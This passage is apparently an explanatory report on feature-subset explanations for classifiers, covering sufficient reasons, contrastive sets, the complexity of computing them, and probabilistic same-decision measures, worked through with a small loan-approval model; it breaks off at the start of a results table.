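# Sparse feature-subset explanations and whether they preserve a classifier's decision

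## What a feature-subset explanation claims

A feature-subset explanation accounts for one of a classifier's decisions by naming a few of its inputs. For example, when a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant may be told that the reasons were income and length of employment, although the software also received the applicant's debts, the age of the account and many other inputs. Explanations of this kind took their present form in explainable AI between 2016 and 2018. Researchers still disagree about what the named inputs are supposed to guarantee.

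A classifier takes a description of a case, made up of features, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The class it returns is its decision. Many classifiers make the decision by computing a score and comparing it with a fixed threshold. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give the example of a pregnancy classifier that computes a probability from three test results and answers "yes" if the probability reaches, say, 90%. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, on the side of the decision made. With a 90% threshold, patients at 91% and 99% both get a "yes", but their margins are 1 and 9 percentage points.

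The feature subset, S, is the set of features that an explanation names, fixed at their values in the input being explained. All other features are free. Most disagreements about these explanations are about how the free features may vary.

### The loan model

Suppose a lender describes each applicant by five yes/no features, numbered 1 to 5, with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The score is the sum of the weights of the features the applicant has, minus 5.5, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 0. One applicant has all five features. Her weights add up to 11, so her score is 5.5. Because the threshold is 0, her margin is also 5.5.

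Now someone tells her that features 1 and 3 explain the approval. She could take this to mean that approval is certain for anyone who has those two features. This is easy to check with a weighted sum, because the score splits into a part that the named features fix and a part that the free features can change. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) uses this decomposition for linear models. Here the fixed part is 4 + 2 − 5.5 = 0.5. Features 2, 4 and 5 add between 0 and 5, so the score cannot fall below 0.5 and approval is certain.

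But she could also take the sentence to mean that approval is likely given those features, which has no definite meaning until someone specifies how probable the values of the free features are. She could take it to mean that the lender would be equally confident about anyone who shares those feature values, or that small changes to her other features would not reverse her approval. The table shows the result of each reading for features 1 and 3, and for feature 1 alone.

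| Reading | Features 1 and 3 | Feature 1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval is certain | Yes; lowest score 0.5 | No; lowest score −1.5 |
| Approval is likely (each free feature a coin flip) | 8 of 8 combinations | 13 of 16 combinations |
| The score stays at 5.5 | No; average 3 under coin flips | No; average 2 under coin flips |
| Approval survives a change in any two free features | Yes; lowest score 1.5 | Yes; lowest score 0.5 |

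Feature 1 alone is therefore a good explanation under one reading, a fair one under another, and a false one under the remaining two. Features 1 and 3 together do better but still leave most of the applicant's margin unexplained. Later sections cover each reading separately.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

The certain reading has the most settled vocabulary. A sufficient reason is a subset that fixes the decision whatever values the free features take. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) define a subset S as a sufficient reason for a classifier f and an input x if, for every other possible input z, f still returns f(x) when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take their values from z. Features 1 and 3 together meet this condition in the loan model. Other authors write "abductive explanation" or "prime-implicant explanation", and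 *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats all three names as equivalent. Some of these authors reserve their term for subsets with no superfluous features. This report follows Bassan and colleagues in not requiring that, so the full set of features is always a sufficient reason, though a useless one.

To exclude such cases, one can ask for a minimal subset, from which no feature can be dropped. Features 2, 3 and 4 form a minimal sufficient reason because their weights add up to 6, which exceeds 5.5, and the guarantee fails without any one of them. They are not a minimum sufficient reason, which is a valid subset of the smallest possible size, because {1, 2} and {1, 3} are each sufficient with only two features. This approval has five minimal sufficient reasons, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 5}, so anyone who presents one of them as *the* explanation has chosen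 it from five.

A contrastive set is a set of features whose values can be changed so that the decision changes. Features 1 and 3 are also a contrastive set, because without them the applicant's total drops to 5 and her score to −0.5, and the lender refuses. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) describe sufficient reasons as answers to "why?" and contrastive sets as answers to "why not?".

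The same pair answers both questions here only because 5.5 is exactly half of 11. In general, a set of features can answer one question but not the other. Shih and colleagues tabulate a small university admissions classifier with four features: work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and grades. The classifier admits a student with all four in her favour. It would reject her if she lacked work experience and had applied before, so those two features form a contrastive set. They are not a sufficient reason, because the classifier also rejects a first-time applicant with work experience who has failed the exam and has poor grades.

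The two notions are nonetheless related. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that each minimal sufficient reason is a minimal "hitting set" of the minimal contrastive sets, meaning that it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set and would miss at least one set if any feature were removed. They also proved the converse, that each minimal contrastive set is a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason must contain a feature from every contrastive set because otherwise all the features in the missed set would be free to vary, and they could change the decision.

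### A subset is not a ranking

Many explanation methods return an importance weight for every feature instead of a subset. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) calls these methods feature-additive because the weights add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and for an uninformative baseline. The best-known are Shapley values, which come from game theory and give each feature its average contribution over all the groups of other features it could join.

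For the loan model, the importance weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, measured against a baseline applicant who has none of the features. The explanation "features 1 and 3" omits feature 2, even though feature 2 has more weight than feature 3. Features 2, 3 and 4 also guarantee approval, and they omit feature 1, which has the most weight. A reader who infers that an omitted feature counted for little has therefore misread the explanation.

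Camburu and colleagues show the same divergence with a toy model that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", otherwise 0. For a review containing both "nice" and "very good", the model returns 0.9, and the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice", which is outside the subset, scores about three times as high as "very", which is inside it. Both answers are correct, but the subset identifies what produced 0.9 in this review, while the Shapley values also reflect what the model would have returned if some of the words had been missing.

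Feature subsets and signed weights each leave out something the other conveys. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine a borrower to whom a model assigns an interest rate of 8%. A subset would name only her debt ratio and credit history, while signed weights would also show that her low debt ratio lowered the rate by 3 points and her short credit history raised it by 11. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, object that a list of weights doesn't indicate which inputs it applies to. A user who sees that "not" raised the score of one sentence may expect the same effect in another sentence, where the word lowers the score. A rule on a subset applies exactly when its conditions hold.

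### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose features 3, 4 and 5 were a steady job, some savings and a clean payment record, and the lender had told the applicant that they guaranteed her approval. She would probably have believed it, but the explanation would have been unfaithful, because the three weights add up to 4 and an applicant with only those features scores −1.5.

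In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one for a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. They also explain why asking people does not test faithfulness. If a system highlighted random meaningful words when the model was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites recent findings that people often find language models' self-explanations persuasive even when the prediction is wrong.

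It is not entirely clear what makes an explanation faithful, or true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning process, and they prefer to measure it by degrees rather than label explanations faithful or unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls testing faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe that process directly and the substitute tests rest on different assumptions. Work on sufficient reasons uses a narrower standard, under which a subset is faithful if the decision holds for all values of the free features. Features 1 and 3 meet this standard, but they don't reveal that the lender's model added up all five weights to reach its score. The narrower standard can be checked, but it covers only the model's inputs and outputs.

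Both standards concern only the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this point about science, where researchers hope that the features a model relies on will reveal how a phenomenon works. A faithful explanation describes only what the model computes. For example, if features 1 and 3 are enough for the model to approve a loan, that is not evidence that people with those features repay their loans.

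### Where the idea comes from

Four lines of work from 2018 shaped the field, but they did not all define the same thing. Shih and colleagues converted Bayesian network classifiers, which decide by computing probabilities, into equivalent diagrams of yes/no questions. They used these to find the smallest sets of features that make all the others irrelevant, which they called prime-implicant explanations after a notion from logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, sought the same guarantee for any model that can be written as logical or arithmetic constraints, including neural networks, and used automated solvers to check it. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) introduced the term "sufficient reason".

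Ribeiro and colleagues set a weaker requirement. Their anchor is a rule under which the prediction stays the same with at least a stated probability, usually 0.95, when the rest of the input varies according to a chosen distribution. For example, if a film review contains "not" and "bad", their sentiment model almost always calls it positive. Shih and colleagues described an anchor as a probabilistic extension of their own notion, for which the probability is always 1. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, defined sufficient input subsets. They replace every feature outside the subset with a stand-in, normally its average value in the data, and look for a minimal subset that still brings the score up to the threshold. This tests only one artificial input, whereas a sufficient reason must hold whatever values the other features take. All four groups could call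 a subset "sufficient" for a decision, so a reader who saw only that word would not know which claim they were making.

### Why small subsets are attractive, and what they cost

Nearly everyone in this literature wants the subset to be small, largely for psychological reasons. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of each variable depends on the others. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and performance on five-way interactions was no better than chance. *The Magical Mystery Four* reports that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in the central store of working memory.

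These limits give a general reason to keep explanations short, but not an exact maximum length. The interaction problems required people to consider all the variables together. A rule such as "approved if features 1 and 3 are present" is easier because a reader can check its conditions one by one. Nine conditions are still a lot to hold in mind, and strict guarantees can require that many. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a US congressman's party from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 prime-implicant explanations, and the two shortest had nine votes each.

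Another argument for brevity is that a rule with fewer conditions applies to more cases. For this reason, Ribeiro and colleagues, who built on their earlier work in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), prefer anchors that cover more of the input space.

The same property makes short explanations risky. When an explanation fixes fewer features, more of the others can change, and there are more ways to overturn the decision. In the loan model, 8 of the 32 possible applicants match an explanation that fixes features 1 and 3, and the lender approves all of them. If the explanation fixes only feature 1, 16 applicants match, and the lender refuses 3 of them. Koriche and colleagues give an invented example in which it takes six features to guarantee a loan approval. An explanation with only two, income and debt ratio, is easy to read, but the lender refuses 2% of the applicants who match it.

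## Subsets that fix the decision for every value of the other features

A sufficient reason allows no exceptions. In symbols, let (x_S; z_F) be the mixed input that takes the features in S from x and the free features F from z. S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

f(x_S; z_F) = f(x) for every possible input z.

A single z that changes the decision refutes S, however odd that z may be.

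In the loan model, all the weights are positive, so the worst-case z is the one in which the applicant has none of the free features. S therefore guarantees approval exactly when the weights of its features add up to more than 5.5. Half of the 32 possible subsets meet this condition, but most of them include unnecessary features. Only {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 5} are minimal, and only the first two are minimum.

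### Finding one minimal subset

Nobody can check every subset of a realistic model's features, since 50 features have more than a quadrillion subsets. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) use a deletion algorithm that needs only one check per feature. It starts with all the features in S and tries removing them one at a time. After each removal, a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints) looks for a counterexample, which is an input that matches x on the features still in S but receives a different decision. The feature goes back into S if the solver finds a counterexample and stays out if the solver proves that none exists.

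For the loan applicant, trying the features in the order 1 to 5 gives the following run.

| Feature tried | Weight left in S without it | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | None | Freed |
| 2 | 4 | Score of −1.5 | Kept |
| 3 | 5 | Score of −0.5 | Kept |
| 4 | 6 | None | Freed |
| 5 | 5 | Score of −0.5 | Kept |

The run ends at {2, 3, 5}. In the opposite order, the algorithm frees features 5, 4 and 3, keeps 2 and 1, and ends at {1, 2}. One pass is enough in either order, because a counterexample found early still matches x on S after the algorithm frees more features.

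The result is always minimal, but which minimal subset the user sees depends on the order in which features are tried. Feature 1 has the most weight, and the first run discards it only because it is tried first. Ignatiev and colleagues had the same problem with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their program tried the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. They concede that such an explanation, though logically correct, gives no reasonable hint of why the image received its class. They suggest first trying to free the pixels far from the centre, where digits rarely have ink.

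### Turning a model into constraints

To test a subset S, the program gives the solver the values of the features in S, a description of the model, and the requirement that the decision be different. If no input satisfies all three, S is sufficient. For features 1 and 3 of the loan model, these conditions reduce to one inequality, 4 + 2 + 3x₂ + x₄ + x₅ ≤ 5.5, where each unknown is 0 or 1. The left side is at least 6, so there is no solution.

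Other models need longer descriptions. A decision tree assigns a class by passing an input through a series of questions, and a random forest takes a majority vote among many such trees. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) turns every path through every tree into a rule of the form "if these answers hold, this tree votes for this class". A forest compares each numerical feature with a limited number of cut-off values, so the description given to the solver records only which interval between cut-offs the value lies in. A last constraint counts the votes and requires another class to win.

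The worked example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease from four features. For a patient with blocked arteries, chest pain, poor circulation and a weight of 70, trees 1 and 3 vote yes and tree 2 votes no. Blocked arteries and chest pain form a minimal sufficient reason, because trees 1 and 3 vote yes whenever both are present, whatever the patient's circulation and weight.

For neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues encode a common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), as linear constraints. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They write the sum as y − s, where neither number may be negative, and add a yes/no variable that forces one of the two to be 0. The neuron's output is then always y. If the sum is 3, then y = 3 and s = 0. If it is −2, then y = 0 and s = 2. Solvers for mixed-integer linear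 programming can use this description directly because they handle linear constraints on both continuous and whole-number variables. The problem gets harder with each neuron, because each one adds a yes/no variable. Twenty neurons have about a million on/off patterns, although a good solver can rule out many of them at once.

The guarantee applies to the model described by the constraints, which may differ from the model in use. Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify the forests in the software library scikit-learn because it averages the trees' probability estimates, whereas the constraints count votes. Numerical precision can also matter. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that the programs that check neural networks often have numerical tolerances and time limits.

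### Contrastive sets and the search for the smallest subset

The duality that Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 implies that every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Conversely, any set S that shares a feature with every contrastive set is sufficient. If it were not, changing the features outside S could alter the decision, so those features would form a contrastive set that shares none with S.

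In the loan model, a set of features is contrastive if losing all of them brings the applicant's total down to 5 or less, which requires a combined weight of at least 6. The condition for a sufficient reason is the same, so both kinds have the same five minimal sets. The subset {1, 4, 5} shares feature 1 with {1, 2} and {1, 3}, feature 4 with {2, 3, 4}, and feature 5 with {2, 3, 5}. Removing any one of its features would leave it with no feature in common with at least one of those sets. The subset {2, 3} shares no feature with {1, 4, 5}, and the lender refuses an applicant who has only features 2 and 3.

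The two families usually differ. In the admissions classifier of Shih and colleagues, a student with all four features in her favour has three minimal sufficient reasons: work experience with good grades, work experience with a first application and a passed exam, and good grades with a first application and a passed exam. The minimal sets that share at least one feature with each of these reasons are the five pairs other than first application and exam. Their table of decisions confirms this: the classifier rejects a student who lacks both features in any of those five pairs and admits one who lacks only the first application and the exam.

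The two kinds of explanation therefore involve the same features overall. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, states that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. A feature that appears in no minimal explanation of either kind may still affect the decision once certain other features have changed.

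The duality also gives a way to find a minimum subset, which the deletion algorithm does not guarantee. The 2018 method keeps a list of contrastive sets, picks a smallest subset that shares a feature with every set on the list, and uses the solver to look for a counterexample. Each counterexample adds a set to the list. For the loan applicant, the method first tries the empty set, and the solver might find that losing features 1 and 2 leads to a refusal, which adds {1, 2} to the list. The method then tries {1}, and the solver returns {2, 3, 4}. Next it tries {2}, which shares a feature with both sets, and the solver returns {1, 3}. No single feature is in all three sets, so the method tries {1, 2}, and the solver finds no counterexample. This subset is minimum because any sufficient reason must share a feature with each of the three sets, and no smaller subset does.

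Finding the smallest subset that intersects every set in a list is itself a hard problem. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can still do it in practice, and that this is often more efficient than searching for a minimum explanation directly.

### Minimal subsets are much easier than minimum ones

Complexity theory describes how the worst-case work grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time usually stays practical as the model grows. A coNP-complete problem is among the hardest problems for which a single counterexample establishes the answer "no", and no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. Problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ can be harder still. Finding a minimum subset is typically one of these, because it requires finding a small S for which every z gives the same decision, and checking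 each candidate S is itself hard.

| Model | Checking one subset | Finding a minimal subset | Finding a minimum subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Linear time | Polynomial time | Not in polynomial time unless P = NP |
| Random forest | coNP-complete | One such check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Neural network | One solver call | One solver call per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) report the results for trees in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, and credit the hardness of the minimum problem to earlier work by Barceló and others. Bassan and colleagues trace the result for neural networks to the same earlier work. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) report the results for forests in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*. Finding the shortest explanation of a decision can therefore be hard even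 for a decision tree, which many people regard as the most readable kind of model.

"Why not?" questions tend to be easier to answer because they require only one input that changes the decision, whereas a sufficient reason must rule out all such inputs. Bassan and colleagues report that finding the smallest contrastive set takes polynomial time for decision trees but is NP-hard for neural networks. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that an algorithm can list every minimal contrastive set for a tree in polynomial time, which is not possible for sufficient reasons.

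Izza and Marques-Silva proved that, in the worst case, it is hard even to confirm that a given subset is a minimal sufficient reason for a forest's decision. Yet their program for explaining decisions by forests of 100 trees averaged less than a second per explanation on 29 of 32 datasets. It was faster than the Anchors software of Ribeiro and colleagues, which does not guarantee that its subsets fix the decision, in 8,438 of 8,746 cases.

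Minimum subsets were hard to compute in practice as well as in theory. Audemard and colleagues allowed ten minutes per input for 250 inputs from each of 15 datasets. They obtained a minimum subset for only ten inputs, all from the same dataset.

They also propose a shortcut for forests, which looks for a subset that fixes the votes of one particular majority of the trees. It is fast because the program can check each tree separately, and the subset is still guaranteed to fix the decision. But the subset may contain unnecessary features, because different trees can form the majority for different inputs. In their example of a forest that identifies orchids, two features are enough to fix one decision, but every subset the shortcut can find has three. Even so, the shortcut usually produced slightly smaller subsets than the solver in their experiments, probably because the program ran it in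 50 random orders and kept the smallest result.

### Neural networks in 2026

In the first experiments on neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues explained small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Finding a minimal subset generally took a fraction of a second on tabular data with 9 to 32 features. It took 53 seconds on average on MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and the program never found a minimum (smallest possible) subset for these images within an hour.

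Two papers from 2026 make the deletion algorithm faster without changing its results. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, try to avoid calling the solver. When the algorithm frees a feature, they work forward from the inputs to compute an interval that must contain each neuron's value. In their example, freeing one of two inputs leaves the predicted class with an output between 1.1 and 1.7 and the other class with one between 0.4 and 1.0. The intervals do not overlap, so the decision cannot change and the feature can stay free. If they do overlap, the algorithm has to call the solver, because the computed intervals can be wider than the true ones. The intervals still simplify the solver's problem, because a neuron whose sum is always positive or always negative no longer needs a yes/no variable.

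Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, instead cut the range of a feature in half and check each half separately. A subset is sufficient only if neither half contains a counterexample. The neurons vary less within each half, so some of their yes/no variables again become unnecessary. Cutting three features this way produces eight smaller problems.

| Method and data | Network | Total time before | Total time after |
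|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, Digits (64 features, 180 inputs) | 6 layers of 12 neurons | 3,505 s | 376 s |
| Intervals, MNIST (784 features, 20 inputs) | 6 layers of 8 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |
| Intervals, MNIST (784 features, 20 inputs) | 4 layers of 8 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |
| Three cuts, Heart-Statlog (13 features) | 4 hidden layers of 16 | 3,318 s | 1,974 s |
| Three cuts, Australian (14 features) | 4 hidden layers of 16 | 6,156 s | 3,867 s |
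| Three cuts, Hepatitis (19 features) | 4 hidden layers of 16 | 463 s | 626 s |

The best result, on the Digits data, cuts the time per explanation from about 19 seconds to 2. Both methods also add overhead that can make them slower than the original, mainly on small networks. On the larger MNIST network, the solver takes only 0.13 of the remaining 2,513 seconds, and the rest goes to other steps, such as computing the intervals and simplifying the constraints.

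None of these networks has more than 100 hidden neurons, and the times rise steeply with size. Without any cuts, Queiroz and colleagues needed 32 seconds for the Australian data with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three, and 6,156 seconds with four. Adding the fourth layer's 16 neurons therefore multiplied the time by 41. A saving of 40%, or even 90%, would not offset that increase.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* changes the model instead. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. The solver can then work on the small networks separately, and the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The paper acknowledges that for ordinary networks, such checks do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Researchers have reached larger networks mainly by limiting the guarantee to small changes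 in the input, as *FAME* (2026) does for a ResNet image classifier. Even with this limit, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports about an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

### An exact guarantee, and a large subset

Sufficient reasons tend to be long. Across 12 datasets, the minimal subsets that Ignatiev and colleagues found contained 60.5% of the features on average, with averages for individual datasets ranging from 28.5% to 86.7%. In the Australian credit data, some decisions needed only one of the 14 features, while others needed all of them. On MNIST, the average was 64% of the pixels, or about 500. Searching for the smallest possible subsets shortened the average explanation by at most about two features in the nine datasets where the search finished.

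The size of these subsets also depends on the model. Shih and colleagues counted 506 prime-implicant explanations across all the decisions of their classifier of congressmen, and each contained between 9 and 13 of the 16 votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and explained their decisions about the same Republican. Their subsets contained three to five votes and were not the same for all four networks. The shorter and longer subsets come from different models, so the shorter ones do not show that the longer ones contained unnecessary votes.

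Much of an explanation's length comes from requiring the decision to hold for every possible input. In the loan model, feature 1 alone leads to approval in 13 of 16 cases, and the three refusals are all for applicants with neither feature 2 nor feature 3. Suppose feature 2 is a salary, feature 3 is a pension, and everyone who applies has at least one of them. Feature 1 would then be enough for every real applicant, but the definition would still require a second feature to exclude people who will never apply. Limiting the guarantee to inputs that can occur would avoid this, but someone would have to specify which inputs those are.

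Images are an extreme case, because the free pixels may take any combination of values and most combinations don't form a recognizable image. Still, some of the extra pixels carry information. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 often fits inside the shape of a 3. A person might highlight only the stroke of the 1, which does not rule out a 3. To guarantee that a network trained on those two digits classifies the image as a 1, the subset must also include blank pixels where a 3 would have ink.

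Critics consider this standard too strict. Arenas and colleagues report the argument that sufficient reasons may be too rigid for practical use because they hold in the worst case, and Bassan and colleagues describe a common complaint that sufficient reasons can be excessively large or uninformative. Supporters of formal methods reply that a shorter subset without the guarantee can be a false explanation. Izza and Marques-Silva warn that such an explanation for one decision may also fit an input that receives the opposite decision, which is serious where safety depends on the model.

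Audemard and colleagues used LIME, a popular method that approximates a classifier near one input with a weighted sum, and extracted subsets that were sufficient for the weighted sum. These subsets were not guaranteed to be sufficient for the forest itself. They could be very short on data about students' job placements, but they were very long on images with 5,000 features, so giving up the guarantee did not ensure short subsets.

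The objection applies only when someone presents a short subset as a guarantee. Feature 1 does not guarantee approval, but it usually leads to approval, and that may be all many applicants want to know.

If a solver can handle the model, it can show whether a short subset guarantees the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues note that their method can check a subset from any source and remove any unnecessary features. Given feature 1 alone, the solver would return a counterexample, such as an applicant with only features 1 and 4, whom the lender refuses. Adding feature 2 or feature 3 would make the subset sufficient. If the model is too large for the solver, people can still try many inputs and may find a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that the subset is sufficient.

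## Subsets that keep the decision with a stated probability

Feature 1 does not guarantee a loan, but the lender approves 13 of the 16 applicants who have it. The same-decision probability (SDP) makes this kind of count precise. Keep the features in S at their values in x, draw values for the free features at random, and ask how often the classifier makes the same decision as it made for x. In symbols,

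SDP(S) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ],

where z is a random input. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, took this measure from work on decision-making by Chen, Choi and Darwiche and used it to judge explanations. Other authors call it precision or relevance.

The result depends on the distribution of the free features. In the loan examples below, each free feature is an independent coin flip. Feature 1 alone then has an SDP of 13/16, or about 81%. Features 1 and 3 together have an SDP of 1, like every sufficient reason. The empty subset has an SDP of 1/2, because the lender approves half of the 32 possible applicants.

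The SDP of the empty subset is the baseline. If a lender approved 96% of applicants, an explanation of an approval could name no features and still meet a 95% requirement. A high SDP is therefore informative only if the reader also knows how common the decision is.

One way to search for a good subset is to fix a required probability δ and look for the smallest subset whose SDP is at least δ. For the applicant with all five features, δ = 0.8 gives {1}. Raising δ to 0.9 requires two features, and the only pairs that qualify, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, already guarantee approval. The other way is to fix a maximum size k and look for the subset with the highest SDP. With k = 1, this again gives {1}, and the user learns that the explanation fails for 3 in 16 matching applicants.

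### Adding a feature can lower the probability

A sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added to it, but adding features to a subset with a high SDP can lower its SDP. For example, a second applicant has every feature except feature 3. The weights of her features add up to 9, so her score is 3.5 and the lender approves her too.

| Subset | SDP, applicant with all five features | SDP, applicant without feature 3 |
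|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 13/16 | 13/16 |
| {3} | 11/16 | 5/16 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 5/8 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

Adding feature 3 to the second applicant's subset fixes that feature as absent. Approval then requires either feature 2 or both features 4 and 5, which happens in 5 of 8 combinations. The longer explanation tells her more about her application, but her SDP drops from 81% to 63% because the added fact counted against her.

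This breaks the deletion algorithm, which works only if a feature it has kept never becomes removable later. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the algorithm tries the second applicant's features in the order 5, 4, 2, 3, 1. It frees features 5 and 4, because the other three still guarantee approval. Freeing feature 2 would leave {1, 3}, with an SDP of only 5/8, so the algorithm keeps it. It then frees feature 3 and keeps feature 1. The run ends at {1, 2}, although {1} alone meets the requirement.

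A second pass would solve the problem here, because feature 2 can be removed once feature 3 is gone. But repeated passes can also fail, as Arenas and colleagues show with a decision tree over three yes/no features and an input that has all three. The tree returns "yes" for every input except those with exactly two of the features. With δ = 5/8, the full set has an SDP of 1, but removing any one feature lowers it to 1/2, so the algorithm stops at once and returns all three. The empty subset would have been enough, because the tree returns "yes" for five of the eight inputs. No algorithm that frees one feature at a time and requires the SDP to stay at or above δ after each step can reach it.

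### A weaker guarantee that is harder to compute

Finding the smallest subset with a given SDP is difficult because a program has to search through the possible subsets and, for each one, count how many combinations of values for the free features preserve the decision. Wäldchen and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) that this problem is NPᴾᴾ-complete for neural networks. NPᴾᴾ is the class of problems that a program could solve quickly if it could guess the right subset and had instant answers to counting questions. It contains Σ₂ᵖ, the class that includes the search for a minimum sufficient reason.

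Even finding a subset close to the smallest possible size is hard in the worst case. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a result by Wäldchen and colleagues for models with d features. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500. Returning the whole input already guarantees a factor of 1,000, so a polynomial-time algorithm cannot guarantee a much better result.

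Searching for these subsets is hard even for decision trees, where a program can easily compute the SDP of a given subset by adding up the probabilities of reaching the leaves that give the same decision. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum subset for any fixed δ, or a minimal subset when the user may choose δ. The result for minimal subsets is more surprising because the deletion algorithm finds a minimal sufficient reason for a tree in polynomial time. Lowering the requirement from certainty to a high probability can shorten the explanation, but it removes the property that made the search easy.

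Kozachinskiy showed in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) that smallest subsets are also hard to approximate for trees, to within about the same factor as for neural networks. The result holds even if the algorithm may miss δ slightly. It assumes somewhat more than P ≠ NP, namely that no algorithm for satisfying logical formulas runs in even close to polynomial time.

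These results all concern the worst case. Arenas and colleagues also solved practical instances with solvers for logical formulas, and they identified some kinds of tree for which the search is easy. One kind is the monotone tree, where gaining a feature never turns a "yes" into a "no". The loan model is monotone in the same sense, which makes the search easier. Fixing a feature that an approved applicant lacks can only lower the SDP, so an algorithm can start by freeing all such features. Fixing a feature that she has cannot lower the SDP, so deletion then works as it does for sufficient reasons.

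### The exception for linear models

Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient method for linear models such as the loan model. They begin with an example of how much smaller a subset can be when the guarantee is only probabilistic. A model has 1,000 yes/no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1,250. For an input with all the features, guaranteeing the decision requires 251 features, the first and any 250 others. The first feature alone has an SDP of at least 0.999999. When coin flips set the other 999 features, they contribute about 500 on average and almost never less than the 250 that the decision requires.

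Computing the SDP exactly is too hard in general, even for a linear model, but a program can estimate it by sampling. An estimate within one percentage point of the true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 random inputs, however many features the model has.

Choosing the features is also simple. Each feature's score is the size of its weight, positive if the feature's value in x supports the decision and negative if it counts against it. For the loan applicant without feature 3, the scores are 4, 3, −2, 1 and 1. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that, if every free feature is set by a coin flip, the k features with the highest scores have the highest SDP of any subset of size k. The program therefore needs to check only one subset of each size. For this applicant, the first two are {1} and {1, 2}, and feature 3 is added last.

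If a candidate's true SDP is almost exactly δ, sampling cannot show which side of δ it is on. The algorithm therefore replaces δ with a target picked at random from a narrow range around it, which makes such a close case unlikely. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a bank customer who asks for a 95% explanation would not mind getting one that holds for 94.9997% of applicants. A lender that needs at least 95% can set the whole range above 95%.

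The method's guarantee assumes that the features are set by coin flips, or at least that they all have the same probability of being present. The inapproximability results for trees and neural networks also assume coin flips, so this case is easier because of the form of the model.

### How much shorter the subsets become

Wang and colleagues made an early comparison of probabilistic explanations with ones that hold with certainty. They used Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and reduced it to 11 features so that they could find the smallest sufficient reasons by trying every subset. They measured SDP under a distribution learned from the data, but their own method searched for the subset with the highest expected score rather than the highest SDP.

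| Explanation | Average number of features | Average SDP |
|---|---|---|
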